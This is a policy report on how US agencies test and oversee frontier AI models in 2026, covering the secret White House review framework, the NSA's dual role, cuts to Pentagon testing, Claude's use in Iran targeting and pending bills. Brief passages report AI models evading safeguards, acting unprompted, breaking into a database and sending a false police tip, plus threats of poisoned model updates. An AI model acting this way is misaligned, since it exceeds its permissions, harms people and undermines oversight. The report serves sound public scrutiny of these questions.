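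The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for an undisclosed set of trusted partners, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It did not publicly explain what had made the models safe enough to return. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

### Whether this is licensing

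Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors that was more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, without legislation authorizing this.

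The administration can answer that it disclaimed any licensing power in the order and that a developer who skips the review breaks no rule. The action against Anthropic was also short and aimed at two models that officials considered dangerous.

The argument is about whether a company could refuse the review and release its model anyway. No developer is publicly known to have tried, and after 12 June each of them knew how quickly the government could shut a model down. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks officials handled the encryption problem well. If his account is right, the review is voluntary mainly in that the penalty for declining it is unwritten.

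A company applying for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, knows when to expect a decision and can challenge a refusal in court. AI developers under the federal framework may have none of these protections, and smaller ones may not know the rules. Officials briefed invited firms on the framework on 4 August, and Semafor found concern in the industry that firms left out would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that the companies that have read the rules are the large ones.

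### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in Maryland on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, the agency was talking to the most advanced developers about carrying out the voluntary testing program. Kosiba would not name the companies, say which models the NSA already used, or confirm that it had received an unreleased one. Access might mean using a company's own service, running the model inside a government-controlled environment, or using it to test the security of classified networks.

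The NSA is a customer for AI models as well as a tester of them, and he said the pace of improvement was pushing the agency to buy and field AI faster, though a person would always "double-, triple-check" that its use was legal. Less than two weeks later, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quoted the agency's cybersecurity chief as saying that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster".

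The NSA is well suited to testing models because it employs some of the world's best hackers and codebreakers, already holds the classified information needed to judge a model's answers, and can protect a model's weights. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test top models properly. An agency that uses a model every day will also learn things about it that a visiting tester would miss.

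The NSA is supposed to warn about the danger to the public from models that can find unknown software flaws, but the same ability is valuable to the agency for spying on foreign computers. It can have access to a model for up to 30 days before anyone outside the developer and the government, so it could look for flaws with a model that defenders don't yet have. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but those limits are in the unpublished framework. The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Nobody has said whether the NSA must report to it what it finds during a review.

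The encryption episode of late 2026 is some evidence that the NSA doesn't keep everything it learns to itself. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then publicly urged organizations to switch to stronger encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. An agency interested only in reading other people's messages might have kept quiet. Still, the NSA had the companies' findings months before the public did.

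The NSA also has a conflict with its own department, the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March 2026. In April, DIGITIMES ran a headline saying that US security agencies had adopted Mythos "despite Pentagon risk label", and Judge Lin noted in August that the NSA had reportedly begun to use the model. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, who wrote the case for excluding Anthropic, had meanwhile described Mythos as belonging to a worrying category of "cyber weapons".

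These positions may be compatible. A model that hunts for software flaws in a sealed laboratory can't sabotage a military operation, even if its maker has poisoned it, so the NSA could distrust Anthropic and still find Mythos useful there. The Pentagon's deadline for removing the company's products was also still months away. But the government's remaining argument in court was about poisoned updates. If the reports are right, the NSA, probably the agency best able to detect such an update, began using Anthropic's newest model within weeks of the exclusion, so either it was not much worried or it thought Mythos was worth the risk.

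In October Trump moved AI policy further towards the intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, who oversees those agencies, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force was to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

### Sixty pages withheld

On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that officials were developing confidential safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers called the strategy "ad-hoc". A White House official, quoted by Protect Democracy from Axios, defended the secrecy of the testing, saying that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

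Protect Democracy requested the text of the AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government refused to release any records, and the refusal became public in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

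| Withheld records | Date | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | Confidential deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

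The national security exemption applies only to classified records, so either the framework became classified after the official spoke to Axios, or the official was wrong. By then officials had briefed private companies on it, which is possible but awkward with classified material. The letter warned of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that falls between the definitions of secret and top secret. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

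The emails show that on 25 June, officials were telling companies which partners could have a model. This was the day before OpenAI announced its limited release and five weeks before the framework existed. The emails are the best documentary support so far for the claim that a form of licensing was already operating.

### Secret questions and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep some parts of testing secret. If a benchmark's questions become public, they end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. Some questions would also reveal what the government knows about weapons or flaws in important software. Thieves could use a detailed report of a model's dangerous capabilities to decide which weights to steal. Developers may also be more willing to provide a model without safeguards if they know the results will stay private.

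However, outsiders cannot check secret results, including the government's own mistakes. Readers of the 2024 joint tests could see how much one model's score shifted within a month and discount small differences accordingly, but an official who receives only a verdict cannot. Protect Democracy adds that the government applies undisclosed rules to each new release, and that outsiders cannot examine them until it is too late to matter. It points to people who must make decisions now, including investors and the California legislators writing AI standards without having seen the federal ones. It also argues that an administration with a record of retaliating against an AI company has not earned blind trust.

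The reasons for secrecy apply much better to test questions and detailed results than to the rules for testing. Publishing how a model becomes covered, how long a review lasts and how a company can contest a decision would not help anyone cheat on a test or build a weapon. In the order, Trump classified only the benchmarking process and did not ask for the framework to be secret. Stan reports that a left-right coalition was calling for its publication by September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the White House had not released it on 10 September.

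### The British alternative

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, a report on two of OpenAI's models. The range, a simulated network for practising attacks, imitates a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in unaided in every run they completed, doing original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

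The institute also reported conditions that make the result less alarming. The models ran without safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and the testers' setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute nevertheless concluded that the findings support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

The British example weakens the argument that companies will stop sharing models if testers publish their results. OpenAI had worked with the institute since 2024, when the institute published o1's hacking scores, and two years later it was still testing OpenAI's models with safeguards off. However, a company might accept publicity in Britain but refuse it from an agency that can also shut its models down. The institute doesn't publish everything, and it kept its 2024 biology findings private. But it has published broad results about a dangerous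 ability, which no American agency has done lately for an American model.

### Models already on classified networks

The public terms of these arrangements do not require anyone to test a model that is already running on a classified network. The June order's review applies to models under development and starts when a developer plans to release one to partners, so a government edition that goes straight to an agency may never trigger it. The order also tells agencies to strengthen the cyber defences of national security systems, but this protects the networks from attackers without testing the models on them. Kosiba's idea of testing classified networks by having AI attack them would not test those models either.

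CAISI's agreements with developers allow assessment after deployment and testing in classified environments, which together could in principle cover a model on a secret network. NIST has not said that CAISI has ever done such a test. CAISI would need the Pentagon's permission, cleared staff and the logs, and an agreement with the developer provides none of these.

The deployments may benefit indirectly, because the CDAO and the NSA belong to TRAINS and could pass on a warning about a commercial model's hacking abilities. Whether they do is not public. Testing how well a model does its work on a classified network is left to the department that runs it.

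## Who checks the Pentagon's own use of the models

Inside the Pentagon, the CDAO is mainly responsible for checking models in use. It also buys AI and writes guidance on testing it. DOT&E, the independent test office, could check the CDAO's work, but it lost about half its civilian posts in 2025. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a 30-day target for fielding new models and created a board that can waive any testing rule not set by statute. Within two months the military was using Claude to help choose targets in Iran.

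### The CDAO's guidance

The CDAO described four kinds of AI testing in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of briefing slides. Model testing measures the model and its data. Systems integration testing checks that the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system. Human systems integration testing examines whether it helps people understand their situation and make informed decisions. In operational testing, the whole system performs representative missions in a realistic setting against realistic adversaries.

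The last two would have had a good chance of catching the problem with the hypothetical navy analyst who stopped opening the original reports. The Pentagon therefore had a reasonable description of the tests it needed about nine months before Palantir offered Claude on a secret network.

CDAO called its frameworks a first step and promised more detailed guidebooks. It also hired Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, to build a framework for testing large language models. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the one-year contract covered measurements of model performance, real-time feedback for military users and test sets for tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports. In February 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which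 covers testing during a system's development.

Guidance like this can help a program test well, but it doesn't give anyone outside the program the power to insist on a test.

### The cut to DOT&E

DOT&E is separate from the programs in that way. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created it more than 40 years ago over concerns that the armed services weren't testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers weren't getting the information they needed.

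Hegseth cut back the office on 27 May 2025 in a two-page memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, put its senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

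A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted authorized posts instead of employees. It found 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, so the Pentagon had restored about a quarter of the posts it cut.

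Most of the $300 million in savings presumably came from contractors, since eliminating 59 civilian posts would save only about $15 million a year, even at $250,000 a post. GAO reports that stopping work on one support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months.

DOT&E also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. It had about three programs for each civilian post before the staff cut, almost six immediately afterwards, and a little under four by January 2026. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But DOT&E staff told GAO that they had to oversee programs outside their expertise, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

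Even at full strength, DOT&E might not have examined the chatbots. Its mandatory work concerns major weapon programs, whereas frontier models reached the Pentagon through cloud services, contractors' software and prototype agreements. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee classified and non-major programs. For now, much of that oversight depends on which programs the director chooses to put on DOT&E's list.

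### The 30-day target

Under Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which also required "any lawful use" contract terms, the CDAO must arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the newest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). This is a primary criterion for choosing models. The requirement is to be able to deploy that fast, which is slightly looser than the order to field every new model within a month that commentators often describe. A supplier that wants the contract has the same incentive under either reading.

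Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to remove. The strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, runs it. His office also published the guidebook on developmental testing, so he can waive requirements to follow his own office's advice. The board can also waive most of the CDAO's guidance, because it isn't in a statute.

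The strategy also requires the CDAO to track how fast the leading projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission effect will mainly decide which AI efforts get money. The strategy orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", which it links to removing ideological "tuning", but no measure of how often a model is wrong on military tasks. A heavily used tool that makes plausible mistakes could do well by these standards.

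Thirty days is enough for some testing. At five minutes an answer, three people could check 3,000 answers in about two weeks. A developer could also give the Pentagon a model before its public release, so that testing could start before the 30-day period does. But a two-month operational trial like the one in the navy example would miss the 30-day target. If a new model arrived every three months, the trial's results would be current for only about a month.

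### Claude in the Iran campaign

Citing The Washington Post, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign against Iran. They say this was more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The Post published its report on 4 March, five days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

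Generating a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't rule out human review. At ten minutes per target, the review would take 167 hours, which seven officers on duty at all times could finish in a day. It is also unclear what "generate" means here. Claude may have found targets in raw intelligence or ranked candidates that analysts had already identified, and the first task leaves far more room for a serious mistake.

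How well an officer reviews a target matters more than how long the review takes. An officer who sees a target's coordinates, its priority and a fluent paragraph of reasons is reviewing evidence that the system selected. If the system left out a report that the building had changed hands, spending ten more minutes on the same screen might not help the officer.

Little is known about how the Pentagon tested Claude for targeting. The court record in Anthropic's lawsuit doesn't show whether the evaluations of each new Claude included it. No operational test of Claude in Maven is public. The Pentagon's rule on realistic testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons probably doesn't apply to Maven, because Maven recommends targets and people decide whether to attack.

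Investigators could test the models after the fact by taking a sample of the campaign's 13,000 strikes and comparing Claude's output, the officer's decision and later evidence about the site. If they checked 300 strikes at random and found no misidentified target, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1%, which still allows for up to 130 wrong targets in the campaign. They would need Maven's logs, if those were kept, and better evidence than aerial photographs, which can show that a building is destroyed but often not who was inside. The Pentagon has not published such a study.

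Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, and that the old system of testing once and deploying indefinitely doesn't suit models that do many tasks and change constantly. But they say the Pentagon hasn't put in place the staff, policies and test facilities to replace it. They write that it expanded its list of classified suppliers in May without expanding its evaluation capacity to match. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI and national security made assurance one of four pillars but didn't name an office to provide it or direct any money to it. The Pentagon's priority AI projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July. Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status.

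Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. That benchmark is from 2025, and models answer its questions from memory, while Maven gives the model documents to work from. Maven's error rate is probably much lower, though outsiders can't say what it is.

They also expect operators to defer too much to a model's confident recommendations, and to distrust and then bypass a model whose faults nobody has mapped. Both could happen, perhaps to the same operator at different times, though the predictions seem to conflict. Without test results, an operator's trust depends on how the answers read and on the last mistake she happened to notice.

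### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon replies that delay is also dangerous. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the strategy came out, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth, quoted by Air University, said the department now treats barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the strategy he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that officials should weigh such risks as if the country were at war.

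This approach has much in its favor. A year-old model may miss things that a new one would catch, and those misses can also kill people. The strategy also proposes learning from use by giving operators AI, gathering their feedback within days and pushing out updates. For a tool that drafts logistics plans, this may work better than a formal trial, because planners soon notice if deliveries fail. Military judgment also matters, since commanders know more than evaluators about how a delay would harm their operations.

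User feedback works much less well for targeting. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building may never learn of the mistake and so can't report it. A commander can weigh the risk of error against the risk of delay only if someone has estimated the error rate. Hegseth compared the two risks for the whole department without giving a figure for either.

Speed and testing also don't have to conflict. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the Pentagon considers modernizing its test methods crucial to getting new equipment to troops faster, though GAO concluded that the Pentagon needed to update its policies to support this.

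### What Congress has required

Congress had already ordered something close to a replacement for the old system. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires a team drawn from across the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and test procedures. The team was due to be set up by 1 June 2026 and has to finish the framework by 1 June 2027. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028 and brief Congress on each step within 30 days.

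The head of the CDAO leads the team, so the office that buys and fields the models also writes the standard for judging them. The law lists information officers, AI officers and purchasing executives as members but not DOT&E, though the defense secretary may add it. The team can also use assessments by other agencies, so the Pentagon could use CAISI's results.

An AI system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, supports the Pentagon's operations or other functions, and is tied to a sensitive information system. Maven would very likely qualify, but a tool that 200 analysts use inside one compartment would not, even if its mistakes were more dangerous. The deadline is also late for models that change so quickly. With a new model every three months, a system in use at the start of the Iran campaign could have changed models seven times by January 2028.

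Other sections deal with parts of the problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a required security policy covering data poisoning and jailbreaks, and a ban on eliminating the cyber red teams that support operational tests unless the secretary first gives Congress a certification. Intelligence agencies must write testing standards for common uses of AI, under a section that also covers publicly available models in classified environments. According to Lawfare, Congress will also see more of the Pentagon's legal analysis on autonomous weapons. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), a steering committee on the future of AI must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

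The National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 was still unfinished in autumn 2026. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO’s FY27 NDAA Recommendations, Revisited* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a Senate vote of 50 to 46 was not enough to bring that chamber's version to the floor. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying models rapidly. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to add safeguards.

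Two proposals from 2026 would apply directly to targeting. One is an intelligence bill that reached the Senate calendar in May (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has a section on clearly labelling AI outputs in targeting work. Without such labels, an investigator can't separate the targets a model proposed from the ones analysts found themselves.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went much further in June with the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The bill would require the Pentagon to complete realistic operational testing, set up logs that investigators can audit, and plan for continuous monitoring before using AI to support lethal targeting. A senior official would have to approve the use in writing, and Congress would get 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterwards. The bill would have covered Claude in Maven. Its main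 weakness is that any under secretary could give the approval, including the one who runs the Barrier Removal Board. The Senate referred the bill, *S. 4656* (2026), to its Armed Services Committee.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write rules requiring those companies to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, past security incidents, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

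The companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days.

This would be an improvement for the Pentagon, which would no longer have to learn from the news that a supplier's model had broken into a database. But it would depend heavily on the companies, which would investigate themselves and certify their own answers. The bill's security guidance would be voluntary, as it was in a similar amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The seven days start only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that is slow to look, or slow to decide that a problem is material, gets more time. The bill's deadlines would not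 have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to find out that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The threshold may also exclude some suppliers. The Pentagon's four 2025 agreements each had a ceiling of $200 million, but actual spending could be much lower, so the rule's effect depends on whether it counts the ceiling or the spending. A small supplier with weak security might fall below the threshold on either measure.

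The bill also mostly requires companies to report to the Pentagon, not the reverse. Banks told Vincent that it would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". A company that can't see how the military uses its model can't report a mistake in Maven. Gillibrand's June bill also required reports from companies, but it would have made the Pentagon notify Congress of incidents within seven days, including those it discovered itself. According to a summary by Fox, Banks has described the reporting language as part of the annual defense act, so it may become law that way.

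### Inspectors and auditors

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate without a new law. The office has cleared staff and a legal right to the department's records, and it could ask for Maven's logs from the Iran campaign. The defense secretary can block an inquiry that touches on sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress why. The inspector general's job is not very secure. President Trump fired the previous inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies.

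GAO is further from the Pentagon's control because it works for Congress, and it publishes most of its findings. Almost everything the public knows about the effects of the cut comes from GAO's review of DOT&E. GAO usually starts a review because Congress asks for one. A Senate committee requested the DOT&E review in its report on the 2026 defense act, and the audit ran from January to June 2026. A similar audit of Maven might take longer than the Pentagon keeps using the model inside it.

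Auditors mainly examine procedures, so their findings would stay useful after a change of model. They can find out whether the Pentagon ran an operational test, who read the results, whether anyone kept the logs and whether officers had time to check targets. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) probably wouldn't send thousands of prompts to a model itself, though it could check the work of an office that had. Neither GAO nor the Pentagon's inspector general is publicly known to have examined a frontier model on a classified network.

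### Evaluators outside government

A university laboratory or a nonprofit evaluator such as METR would need permission to do the same work from organizations with an interest in the result. The Pentagon could decide who got access, what they saw and what they published. People can't apply for a clearance on their own, so an agency or a cleared contractor would have to sponsor the evaluators. The developer or the Pentagon would have to provide the model, and the Pentagon would have to provide the tools, documents and logs used with it. The government would also have to review the evaluators' text before publication, because anyone with access to classified information signs an agreement to allow this.

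No independent evaluator is publicly known to have tested a government edition of the models. Scale AI worked on test methods, but as the CDAO's contractor. The nuclear security agency that tested Claude for weapons knowledge is part of the government, and it tested commercial models. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's break-ins, but those also involved commercial models.

Outsiders could write a test for cleared staff to run, and the staff would release only the scores. The nuclear agency and Anthropic worked around secrecy in a similar way when they built the nuclear classifier. The outsiders would have to trust that the staff had run the test properly, and could not examine the failures to find the causes.

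The main laws on frontier AI provide little oversight of the Pentagon's use. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It still covers commercial models sold in Europe, even if an army also uses a version of them, so European regulators might find a fault that the government version shares. But they have no authority over Claude Gov, which Anthropic sells only to US national security customers.

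Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. A government edition that has had further training might count as a substantial modification. But developers may redact these reports to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A developer could probably comply without revealing anything useful about a classified model.

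The table compares the possible evaluators. The entry on DOT&E's reporting draws on an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which cites the legal requirement for an unclassified version of DOT&E's reports.

| Evaluator | Access to a model in use | Independence | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Extensive, as buyer and manager | Low, because it chose the products | Reports inside the Pentagon; the Pentagon must brief Congress on the 2026 act's assessments |
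| DOT&E | Can oversee classified tests, with fewer staff and less secure workspace; may not cover chatbots | Separate from the programs, but the defense secretary can cut it | Reports to Congress, with an unclassified version |
| Pentagon inspector general | Legal right to records; the secretary can block sensitive inquiries | Separate from the programs, but the president can fire the head | Publishes reports without the classified parts |
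| GAO | Cleared staff and access to records, usually after a request from Congress | High, because it works for Congress | Publishes unclassified reports |
| NSA | Cleared staff and its own use of frontier models | Part of the Pentagon | Very limited |
| CAISI | Needs the Pentagon's permission | Outside the Pentagon, but relies on developers' consent | Officials told it to pause public reports in June 2026 |
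| Developer | Little after delivery; OpenAI has promised cleared staff | Low, because it sells the model | Limited by secrecy rules and its contract |
| Cloud host or contractor | Can often see prompts and answers | Low, because it sells the service | Limited by secrecy rules and its contract |
| Outside researchers | None; they can test only commercial or open models | High | Free to publish, because they have seen nothing secret |
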